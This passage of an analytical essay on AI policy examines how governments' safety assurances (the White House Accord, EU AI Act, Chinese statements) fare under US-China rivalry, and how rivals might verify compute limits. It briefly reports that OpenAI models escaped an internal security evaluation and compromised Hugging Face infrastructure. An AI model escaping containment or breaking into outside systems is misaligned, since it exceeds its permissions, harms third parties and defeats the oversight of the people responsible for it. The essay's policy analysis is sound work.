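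Schmid and colleagues also suggest that governments can undo their own reassurance by listing too many risks. An EU list may offer a remedy for each risk, but someone who reads about privacy, manipulation, deception and unexplained decisions may still end up more worried. Chinese documents, which discuss risk more briefly, might make it easiest to imagine daily life carrying on smoothly in the future. If so, a government that is honest about the dangers may reassure its people less than one that leaves them out.

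Kirke and Steele (2023), in *Ontological security, myth, and existentialism*, draw on the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who thought that people fear something less once they have a name for it and a regular way of dealing with it. On that view, an official list could instead calm people by turning a vague unease about AI into separate problems, each with someone responsible for it.

Kinnvall and Mitzen suggest that the calm might be shallow. They argue that leaders often respond to public anxiety by naming a specific danger and promising to remove it, which leaves the anxiety itself untouched. A mother might accept that regulators have made her son's AI tutor accurate and private, and still wonder what work will be left for him when he grows up, a question no safety test of the tutor could answer.

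Researchers could help settle the disagreement by giving some people a vague warning about AI, others a short list of risks with remedies, and others a long one, and then asking how worried they were. If Schmid and colleagues are right, the long list should cause more worry than the short one. If Blumenberg was right, both lists should cause less worry than the vague warning. Both could be right, in which case governments would do best to name a few risks and explain clearly what they are doing about each.

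Most people, however, will never see the full list. Kirke and Steele cite the political scientist Murray Edelman, who argued that the public is often reluctant to engage with the details of politics and that politicians offer simple stories instead. Many more people hear a phrase such as "trustworthy AI" than read the annex that explains what could go wrong. The public is most likely to hear about the annex after an accident, when a journalist can use it to show that officials had known about the danger.

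## Does rivalry weaken governments' assurances to their own people?

The British military historian Michael Howard argued in 1982 and 1983 that a defence policy has two audiences. Deterrence means persuading an adversary that it would lose far more than it could gain by attacking. Reassurance means persuading a government's own people, and those of its allies, that military action or preparation is worth the burden. The two aims can conflict, because a weapon that impresses an adversary may also frighten the people it is meant to protect. *Deterrence and Reassurance*, a 2009 essay by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, quotes both definitions and Howard's warning of "a serious disjunction" between the aims.

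Premise 5 and the conclusion contain a similar claim about AI, that a government's effort to keep up with a rival makes its promises at home harder to keep or believe.

### The missiles that alarmed Europe

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear weapons and was deploying a new missile, the SS-20, that could hit Western Europe. Some European leaders wondered whether an American president would still risk American cities to defend theirs. In December 1979 NATO offered Moscow talks on limiting medium-range missiles and threatened to deploy more of its own if Moscow refused. Supporters of this "dual-track" decision hoped that American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe would deter the Soviet Union and convince Europeans that the United States would stand by them.

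Many Europeans drew the opposite conclusion. Risso (2022) records in *Deterrence & Reassurance* that nearly 3 million people across Western Europe protested against the missiles in October 1983. American weapons had become accurate enough for limited nuclear strikes, and in 1980 President Carter adopted a plan to answer a Soviet attack by hitting leaders and military targets instead of cities. Strategists thought this made the threat of retaliation more believable, but it suggested to people living near missile bases that governments were preparing to fight a nuclear war in Europe. Howard wrote that perhaps Europeans ought to feel safer once the missiles arrived, but he doubted that they would.

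In a letter to The Times, Howard (1981) described the two camps as caught in the same trap. One side treated the missiles as essential to deterrence and a test of loyalty to the alliance, and the other maintained that they made nuclear war more likely. Howard did not think the protesters were right about the danger, so his argument was about what people would believe, the second of the two readings of "undermine".

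Military strength had reassured Europeans before. As Risso explains, Howard compared the American nuclear guarantee to the comfort a child gets from its parents or an invalid from a doctor. The guarantee had worked so well that Western Europeans had grown reluctant to contribute to their own defence. The new missiles probably alarmed people because they drew attention to how a war might go, which the old guarantee had let everyone ignore.

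Lewis complains that speakers at conferences in 2009 reversed Howard's argument by citing him to show that reassuring allies takes more weapons than deterring an adversary. Howard's remedies were mostly political. He wanted governments to put Soviet power in perspective and to show that they could defend Europe at a bearable cost. He called the "exaggerated melodrama" of the phrase "the Soviet Threat" counterproductive.

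The protests did not stop the missiles, which began arriving in November 1983. Earlier that year, voters in West Germany and Britain had returned governments that supported them. But Risso cites research finding that the movement weakened the nuclear strategy from within and made room for arms control talks. So a policy meant to reassure people can alarm millions of them without losing majority support, and a large protest is a poor guide to how many people have stopped believing their government.

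### Four ways rivalry could weaken an assurance about AI

**Leaders stress the foreign threat to win support.** In late May 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that winning the AI race required clearing "bureaucratic hurdles" put up by state legislatures and "woke" politicians in Washington, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Around the start of September Trump said China was driving Americans' anger at data centres. Residents near them disagreed, according to a South China Morning Post story in The Star (2026), a Malaysian newspaper.

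Such statements can win over people who worry about China, but they also make the world sound more dangerous, which is what Howard disliked about talk of the Soviet threat. The remark about data centres carries a further risk. People who object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, and then hear the president blame China, learn that the government has not understood their complaint. They then have less reason to believe its next assurance on any subject. Overall, trust could rise or fall, depending on how many people rally and how many take offence.

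**Secrecy hides the evidence people would need to judge their government's assurances.** In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which the government would review frontier models before release. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft went to Washington on 4 August to go over the draft. Fortune (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. Two days later, Fortune added that the public would not learn which models the framework covered, what thresholds applied or who the government's trusted partners were. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the document (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They praised the government's aims but objected to the confidential process.

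A short calculation shows why secrecy matters even if the review is excellent. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 60% chance that the government has the risks under control. If the government always gives an assurance when it does, and gives one half the time when it does not, hearing the assurance should raise the citizen's estimate to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%

If the wish to look strong in front of a rival makes the government give the assurance in 90% of the cases where it is false, the same words should raise the citizen's estimate only to 62.5%, although they may be just as true. The citizen could regain some confidence from test results, but only if someone publishes them.

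Rivalry may be one reason for keeping the framework secret. Officials might fear that foreign developers or criminals would learn from the test details, and companies prefer not to reveal what their unreleased models can do. Neither concern obviously requires hiding which kinds of model the government reviews.

**A promise of safety depends on what the rival does.** A dangerous AI system can cause harm far from where its developer built it. Suppose two countries each have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident that would affect both, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 19%. If one government cuts the risk from its own AI industry by 80%, to 2%, the total falls only to about 12%, which reduces the danger to its citizens by about 38%.

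A government could respond by seeking the rival's cooperation, but Washington has been reluctant to do so. The White House statement *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (February 2026) listed "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of the American delegation's speech. On 2 October, three days after announcing new safety commitments by American companies, Trump was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star. He did, however, speak of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi Jinping in November. Stronger defences at home can also reduce the danger from foreign AI, so a government's assurance can still be true if it refuses to cooperate, but it then depends more on those defences.

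**A government contradicts itself if it says both that it cannot slow down and that it will take the time needed.** On 29 September Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, which he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and announced a safety agreement with the heads of the leading AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The government's 2025 AI Action Plan had similarly combined the removal of regulations with better evaluations, research on how models work, and measures against biological threats, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, its entry in AGORA's database of AI policies.

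Speed and safety conflict only when safety takes longer than the schedule allows. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, sitting beside Trump at the White House, said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict" and that safety is how companies earn trust. This is plausible for flaws that customers notice and engineers can fix in a week. But if a model needed six more months of testing, a government that had promised both speed and safety would have to break one promise. Trump's comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution also shows that he has economic reasons to avoid delay, which would remain even if China stopped competing.

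Officials have made statements that fit each of the four mechanisms. These statements can show that a mechanism is at work, but not how strong it is. Only the first two statements under the foreign threat heading, those of Sacks and Trump, explicitly blame competition or give it as the reason for urgency.

### Trump's "form of protection"

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is the most prominent American assurance of the year. An executive order of the same day made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for all AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division, xAI, signed the one-page document. Trump compared it to a constitution and said that "it really is a form of protection" (Political Wire, *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal*, 2026). He also called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

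"Protection" is a strong word to use to the public when the companies' commitments are only "morally binding", which implies that nobody will impose a penalty. The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

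The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force, and the White House published a timetable, reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The controls should, among other things, stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

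These dates make the promise easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet all its own deadlines and still release several models before its auditor had reported on any of them.

The companies also choose and pay the people who will check them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and that arrangement works as well as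 it does partly because those auditors follow common standards and face penalties for signing off false accounts.

The timetable does not depend on what Chinese developers do, so a Chinese breakthrough would not release OpenAI or Google from hiring an auditor. But a breakthrough might tempt them to give the auditor less time or access, and a voluntary agreement would do little to prevent that.

The Accord is also evidence against a simple version of premise 5. In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden order that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. If rivalry steadily made officials less cautious, oversight should have kept shrinking. Instead, the administration introduced a federal review in June 2026, the Accord in September and deadlines in December, while competition with China was as intense as ever. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to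 an alarming series of safety failures. Serious incidents can evidently push a government towards caution even during a race. Rivalry may still have influenced the form of these measures, since people who want to move fast prefer voluntary rules to binding ones.

The government may yet adopt binding rules. The Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who signed the Accord, called it only "a start".

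The December meeting also produced a more traditional assurance. AI companies had recently made discoveries that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The White House said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This wording does not rule out a limited or later threat, which is why a careful official would choose it. This assurance does depend on rivals, because a discovery may be harmless while only a few American companies have it, and become dangerous if a foreign intelligence service finds a better version and keeps it secret.

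### Promises from Beijing and Brussels

China's government said after the November summit that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This assurance addresses the main concern of a citizen who fears runaway machines, but it does not specify which humans should have control, how anyone would know that they had lost it, or who would inspect. Beijing also cannot deliver it alone, because it describes what both countries should do.

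China's 2023 Interim Measures require companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. These checks cover political content as well as safety, and the public sees little of the results. Chinese citizens who want to know whether human control is real therefore have to rely mostly on the government's word, as Americans do with the federal review.

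The European Union has put more of its assurance into law. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and an outside body, the European Commission's AI Office, enforces them. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Week in AI Governance*, judged that the code considerably strengthened the companies' earlier commitments because it added a way to enforce them.

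The EU's incident-reporting system had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with American state laws, which recent assessments suggest may be ill-equipped for similar events. The article's title continues "If We're Lucky", a warning against reading too much into one disclosure. A duty to report also does not prevent accidents, and OpenAI could notify the AI Office only after the models had escaped.

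The EU's legal duties under the AI Act do not lapse if the United States or China moves faster, but political support for them might. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by up to 16 months. It said the change would simplify the rules and make European companies more competitive. The technical standards that companies needed were also late. Competition in general therefore put pressure on the EU's assurance to its public, but no particular rival did. The Act's exemption for military systems matters more here, because it means the assurance does not cover the kind of AI that great-power rivalry affects most.

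| Assurance | What it promises | Who checks | Does it depend on a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | Internal controls, audits and board oversight at six companies | The companies' own teams and boards, and auditors they hire | Not in its terms, but companies could water it down if they fell behind |
| **US review of frontier models** | A government look at powerful models before release | Federal officials, in private, if the company takes part | It cannot cover models that foreign companies do not submit |
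| **China's statement** | AI "always under human control" | No inspector named | Yes, because it covers both countries |
| **EU AI Act** | Safety duties and incident reports for general-purpose models | The European AI Office | Not legally, though competition affects support for the rules |

### What the polls can tell

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, nine days after the Accord, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data reported that result in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), which compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

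The most informative of these numbers is the 8% who say AI is developing too slowly. American leaders have said for years that the country must not fall behind China. If that message had persuaded people to want faster development, that share should be higher. But the figure does not show that the message made anyone more worried, because nobody knows how Americans would have answered without it.

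None of these questions measures whether people believe official assurances. Someone can think that AI is moving too fast and still trust the government to keep it safe, or welcome AI and trust no one to keep it safe. Quinnipiac's wording also groups somewhat concerned people with very concerned ones, so the 73% includes many who may rarely think about the subject.

The OECD's 2023 survey on trust in government, which did not ask about trust in relation to the AI race, covered nearly 60,000 adults in 30 member countries. On average, about 39% had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 44% had low trust or none. Officials in the average country therefore face more sceptics than believers when they give an assurance on any subject. The United States did not take part and China is not an OECD member, so the survey is most useful for Europe.

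### Other explanations for the distrust

Being ahead may comfort people. In Howard's account of the nuclear guarantee, Europeans found it easy to live under the protection of a stronger power, and Americans could feel the same about having the best AI. The polls do not rule this out, since Americans might worry even more if China were ahead. But the polls do show that leading the world in AI has not made most Americans comfortable with its pace.

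Attitudes to AI also differ by region in a way that rivalry does not explain well. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. If rivalry were the main source of nervousness, Europeans would be calmer than Americans, because Europe is much less involved in the race. People in Asia, who live closest to the rivalry between China and the United States, would be among the most anxious. Faster economic growth or better experiences with new technology may matter more. However, excitement about AI is different from trust in a government, and a regional pattern is weak evidence of Chinese opinion.

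People have plenty of reasons for distrust that do not involve China. They may fear for their jobs or dislike the companies. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anyone who read both stories would have had good reason to doubt the promise of self-policing, regardless of China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who was at the White House that day, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, which suggests that the companies know they have their own problem with public trust.

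Rivalry could still be partly to blame, indirectly, if competition with China, and not only with other American laboratories, made OpenAI's executives less patient with warnings.

None of these surveys isolates rivalry as a cause. An experiment can do so by changing only what people hear about it. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned respondents to read a nationalist message about an AI arms race with China, a message about the risk of war, an appeal to common humanity, or no message. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. Random assignment suited the purpose, but they asked about policy rather than belief in assurances, and few of the respondents had ever used a chatbot in 2018.

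An updated experiment could give everyone the same official promise that outside auditors will check powerful models. One group would read only the promise, a second would also read that a Chinese company is close behind, and a third would instead read that an American company is. If news of either competitor reduced belief in the promise equally, people would be reacting to haste in general. If only news of the Chinese competitor reduced it, the conclusion would have its first direct support. If that news made people trust their government more, as a foreign threat sometimes does, the conclusion would be wrong on its second reading, at least in the short run.

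Real events are harder to use. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was the clearest sudden sign of Chinese progress in AI, so a researcher might compare people surveyed just before it with people surveyed just after. But R1 came out on the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's AI order, so a change in trust that week could have come from the Chinese model, the new president or the loss of the order's safety rules.

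## Can rival governments reassure each other about AI?

A government that struggles to keep its promises at home during a race could try to make the race less intense. Reassurance between states is a government's effort to persuade a rival that it does not intend to attack or exploit that rival. If Washington and Beijing could reassure each other, each could spend longer testing its models without fearing that the other would use the delay to get ahead. But friendly speeches may not be enough to reassure a rival, because a government that planned to exploit it would make them too.

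### Gestures that an aggressor can't afford

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argued that sincere states can show their sincerity through costly signals. A gesture builds trust only if a state planning to exploit its rival would be unwilling to make it. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

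The stag hunt shows why expense alone does not make a gesture reassuring. In that game, mutual racing was worth 2 to each state and mutual restraint 4, while racing alone was worth 3 to a security-seeking state and 5 to a greedy one. Winning a rival's trust therefore gains a security-seeking state 2, because both sides can move from racing to restraint, but it gains a greedy state 3, because that state can race while its rival holds back. If the gesture were simply to burn money, a greedy state would match any amount a security-seeking state was willing to burn.

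The gesture therefore has to be worse for a greedy state than for a security-seeking one. Suppose a state could open its data centres to inspectors. A security-seeking state might lose 1, because the inspectors would learn some of its secrets. A greedy state would also lose 1, and it could no longer race unnoticed. Once inspectors caught it, its rival would race too, and the greedy state would get 2 instead of 5. It would lose 4 in all, more than the 3 it hoped to gain, so only the security-seeking state would offer inspections.

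A gesture can help even if some greedy states would also be willing to make it. Suppose a state needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival is security-seeking and starts out 60% sure. If every security-seeking state would make the gesture, it is enough if a quarter of greedy states would not. If the state starts out only 30% sure, nearly 80% of greedy states must be unwilling to make the sacrifice. Rivals that distrust each other deeply need the gestures that demand the most sacrifice, and their leaders are the least likely to risk them.

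Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. Signals worked much as he had predicted, but players cooperated less often than the model implied, and their cooperation depended on how much they trusted each other beforehand. Governments may be harder to persuade than individual players, because leaders usually interpret a rival's behaviour together with advisers. In an experiment by Carly Wayne, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, groups started with a stronger view of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less in response to new information.

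The timing of the cost also matters. HKU's *Faculty members* page summarises research by the political scientist Kai Quek, who distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A state bears sunk costs at once and can't recover them. It bears tied-hands costs only if it breaks its word, and instalment costs gradually after it sends the signal. It bears reducible costs at once but can recover them later, depending on what it does. In Quek's experiments, all four made a signal more believable when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. A government might send a reducible-cost signal by building expensive monitoring equipment into a new data centre, if it could recover the money only through years of civilian use.

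### Six proposals and what they would cost

| Proposal | Cost to a greedy state | What its rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | Almost nothing until it breaks its word | Very little about its intentions |
| **Incident channels** | Almost nothing | Its explanation of a particular event |
| **Shared safety research** | Little, and it may gain useful knowledge | Which dangers its researchers take seriously |
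| **Unilateral restraint** | High if it gives up something useful for an attack | A good deal, if outsiders can see that the restraint is real |
| **Unverified limits on training** | Little, since it can train in secret | Very little |
| **Verified limits on computing power** | The chance to race unnoticed | More than from any of the others |

An incident channel fails Kydd's test but can still be worth having. It is meant to keep an accident from looking like an attack, and even two greedy states would want to avoid a war that neither had planned. Public declarations can also be somewhat credible, because leaders may be punished for breaking them. In experiments from Quek's research, leaders who promised not to fight and then fought anyway lost public support. Such promises are less credible where the government controls what the public hears.

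Sharing research disadvantages honest participants. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that reporting a failure can make everyone safer, but the laboratory that reports it bears the burden and may show attackers where to look. Some safety research is also useful to armies, since a method that makes an AI agent follow instructions reliably would work for a military agent too.

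Washington's decision to sell H200 chips to China was a poor signal of unilateral restraint. The United States stood to gain money and influence from the sales, so a greedy state would have made the same offer.

Chinese companies have recently been more careful with their models. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026 that found only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Since then Tencent has published an 81-page report that includes outside tests, Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, and Alibaba has kept its most powerful version closed. Moonshot's step comes closest to a costly signal, because the company gave up something customers might have paid for. But it could still keep a more capable version for itself or for the state. Thorbecke also notes that Beijing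 has its own reason to restrain autonomous machines, which could threaten the Communist Party's control. These measures reveal little about China's intentions towards the United States, but they suggest that the two governments fear some of the same accidents.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

No treaty lets the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. Each government relies on satellites, trade records, spies and tests of any models the other country's companies release.

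These methods are good at finding large sites. If the two countries banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a run at that limit would occupy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, assuming each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A building that uses so much electricity is hard to hide. A government could divide the run among ten smaller sites, but training would be slower and more people would know about it.

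Counting chips is much harder. If China left 1% of its estimated 4.6 million AI chips out of its declaration, and each was as powerful as an H100, those 46,000 chips would be more than enough for the banned run. Since smuggled chips may account for around a third of China's computing power, no outsider could currently count that accurately. Verifying a limit would require records from the factories and from every later buyer, including those who bought illegally.

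Inspectors would have an easier job at a declared site. The owner could keep records of what the chips had computed, and the inspectors could repeat a random sample of those computations. If a tenth of the records were false, a sample of 30 would contain at least one false record about 96% of the time. These methods are still research proposals, and the owner would have to trust that the checking equipment did not copy its model.

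Some promises would be nearly impossible to verify even with full access to declared sites. Inspectors can't find every copy of a model file, and better training methods can make a limit on computing power meaningless. If the computing needed to train a given model halved every year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what once took eight times as much computing. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is just as hard to check. An inspector could watch an officer approve a strike in a demonstration, but a software update could remove that step the next day, or the officer might approve 200 strikes an hour without reading about any of them.

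### Two audiences at once

A government may find a gesture that would convince its rival but be unable to make it because of opposition at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared a leader in a negotiation to someone playing at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at the first. Legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the second, and some of them can block whatever the leader agrees to at the first. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

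This applies to authoritarian states as well. In 1930, Japanese officials interpreted the constitution as giving the armed forces a special role in approving the London naval treaty. Xi needs the army and the technology industry to carry out an AI agreement, even though he does not need a Senate majority to approve it.

Putnam's main example shows how international and domestic bargaining can help each other. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised faster growth, and President Carter promised to end controls on American oil prices. The three governments did almost everything they had agreed to. Putnam concluded that foreign pressure had been necessary, but that it worked only because a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy for domestic reasons. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to give in to demands that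 he privately welcomed. An AI agreement would be most likely to succeed in the same way, if American and Chinese officials who already want stricter testing used the other country's demands to win the argument at home.

Leaders can also break promises they meant to keep, which Putnam called involuntary defection to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. Inspections are little help against it. Beijing might believe that a president intends to honour an agreement but expect Congress or the next president to overturn it. When Nvidia's approved shipments to China stopped in November, Chinese officials could reasonably have wondered whether the White House had changed its mind or lost a fight with its own critics.

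A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of agreements that could win approval at home, can be useful in bargaining. American negotiators warned Panama several times that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators, which made further American concessions less likely. A similar warning about AI might win better terms from Beijing, but a leader who describes China as an enemy in every speech can shrink the win-set until no agreement is possible. People in China hear these speeches too. The Action Plan's line about "global dominance" was meant for American readers, but it undercut people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

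Experiments in China suggest that the way a leader explains a concession affects public approval at home. In 2015, according to HKU, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested several explanations for backing down in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above the baseline for concessions when the leader cited China's peaceful identity or the harm conflict would do to its development. It fell below the baseline when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats. If the same is true of AI, an American official who boasts of forcing China to accept a limit makes it harder for China to accept one. In a later study, Quek and John Koo found that the Chinese government could lose less public approval for ending a trade conflict by presenting the result as a win. If Washington also claimed a win, that could undo the effect, even if the United States had backed down.

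Politicians may also overestimate how much the public would object. Kertzer and colleagues compared 4,852 American foreign-policy elites with 13,687 members of the public in surveys from 2004 to 2024 and found that the elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it really was. This is a reason to ask Americans about an AI agreement with China before assuming they would reject it, though it does not show that they would support it.

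### Does it help to see the other side's view?

Butterfield blamed the security dilemma on an inability to enter into other people's fear, so an obvious remedy is to have people imagine how their country looks to its rival. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024) with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They measured whether people in each country thought as the theory describes, and whether prompting them to take the other side's perspective changed their policy preferences.

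People in both countries, especially Chinese respondents, tended to see their own side's actions as defensive without recognising how those actions looked to the other side. Taking the rival's perspective significantly affected people's policy preferences, but it often led them towards escalation instead of cooperation. It could backfire when they saw a threat to their country's identity or goals. This may be because people draw different conclusions from the exercise. Someone who imagines how Beijing sees American chip controls may realise that Chinese leaders feel cornered, or may decide that those leaders are determined to overcome the controls, which should therefore be tighter.

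The tendency is also hard to change by other means. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that should in theory ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear increases the other's. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The result for the prompt about offensive and defensive weapons is discouraging for AI, because attack and defence are harder to tell apart in software than in most weapons.

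Other studies are more hopeful. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) used existing survey and experimental data from both countries and found that perspective taking reduced support for escalation, though nationalism increased it more consistently. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, which had 6,292 respondents, prompts to consider other countries' views modestly increased support for international cooperation, but only among people with weak party loyalties. Together, the experiments suggest that empathy has a small effect that depends on people's existing beliefs about the rival.

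These results may still be relevant to governments, even though they come from ordinary citizens, who do not negotiate treaties. Kertzer analysed 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and the public and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. A more serious limitation is that participants spend only a few minutes on a survey prompt, whereas diplomats may deal with the same counterparts for years. The experiments also did not ask about AI.

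### When a pause would be in a country's interest

Self-interest may be a better basis for restraint than sympathy. Roussel and colleagues model two states that must each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races gets a speed advantage over one that pauses, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the result. They measure the cost of that catastrophe, *C*, in units of what a safe win is worth. A state whose rival has paused should pause as well if

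*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) / 0.15 − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *B* measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. In a winner-takes-all race between equals, *W* is 1 and *P* is 0.5. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues examine, *B* is 1.5 and the threshold is about 1.6, so each state should join a mutual pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. By a similar formula, a state should pause while its rival races only if that ratio, *C*, is at least 8.9.

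Between 1.6 and 8.9, both states would rather pause together than race, but each would race if it expected the other to, as in the stag hunt. Below 1.6 both race, and above 8.9 neither needs to trust the other.

If one state is slightly ahead, with a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should join a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.4. The laggard should join only once *C* reaches 2.8, because it is likely to lose a race in which neither side cuts corners. Whether a pause can last therefore depends on how great the laggard thinks the danger is.

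A threshold of 1.6 is low if the catastrophe could include human extinction, and it depends on the generous assumptions that pausing removes all the danger and that one of the states still gets a safe superintelligence in the end. If a pause reduced the risk only from 15% to 10%, and racing gave the same speed advantage, the threshold would rise to about 6. Governments may also think racing is less dangerous than the model assumes. If they put the risk at 5%, and a pause again removed all of it, the threshold would be about 6.8. Small disagreements about how dangerous the technology is, or how much a pause would help, can therefore determine whether a government favors mutual restraint or racing.

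The model also treats each state as a single player making one choice. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections and rival factions may lead a government to act against its country's long-term interest, and that a pause could fail for lack of verification even if both states wanted one. To show that governments are taking the risk more seriously, they cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, polls of Americans, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is Western, and it includes Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, so it is a weak guide to how Xi or Trump would estimate *C*.

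Critics of a pause are often objecting to one country pausing alone. In response to a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The model also implies that a state should not pause alone unless it thinks the danger is extreme. The disagreement is over whether China would join a pause, and Alibaba's plan does not settle that.

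### The summits of 2026

By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders agreed on a way to communicate about AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) described a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

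The channel would matter most after an event like the July escape from OpenAI's own security test. If an American company's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, Washington would have wanted to explain within hours that nobody had ordered it. Beijing would have been more likely to believe the explanation if Washington had a history of reporting minor incidents honestly. The channel could therefore become more valuable with use, even though setting it up required no sacrifice from either side.

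Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described hand-holding, a brief hug and unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. Washington had issued new export rules three days earlier. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip restrictions first among possible tests of the improved relationship. By Kydd's standard, Beijing had more reason to heed the restrictions than the hug, because the restrictions cost American companies sales.

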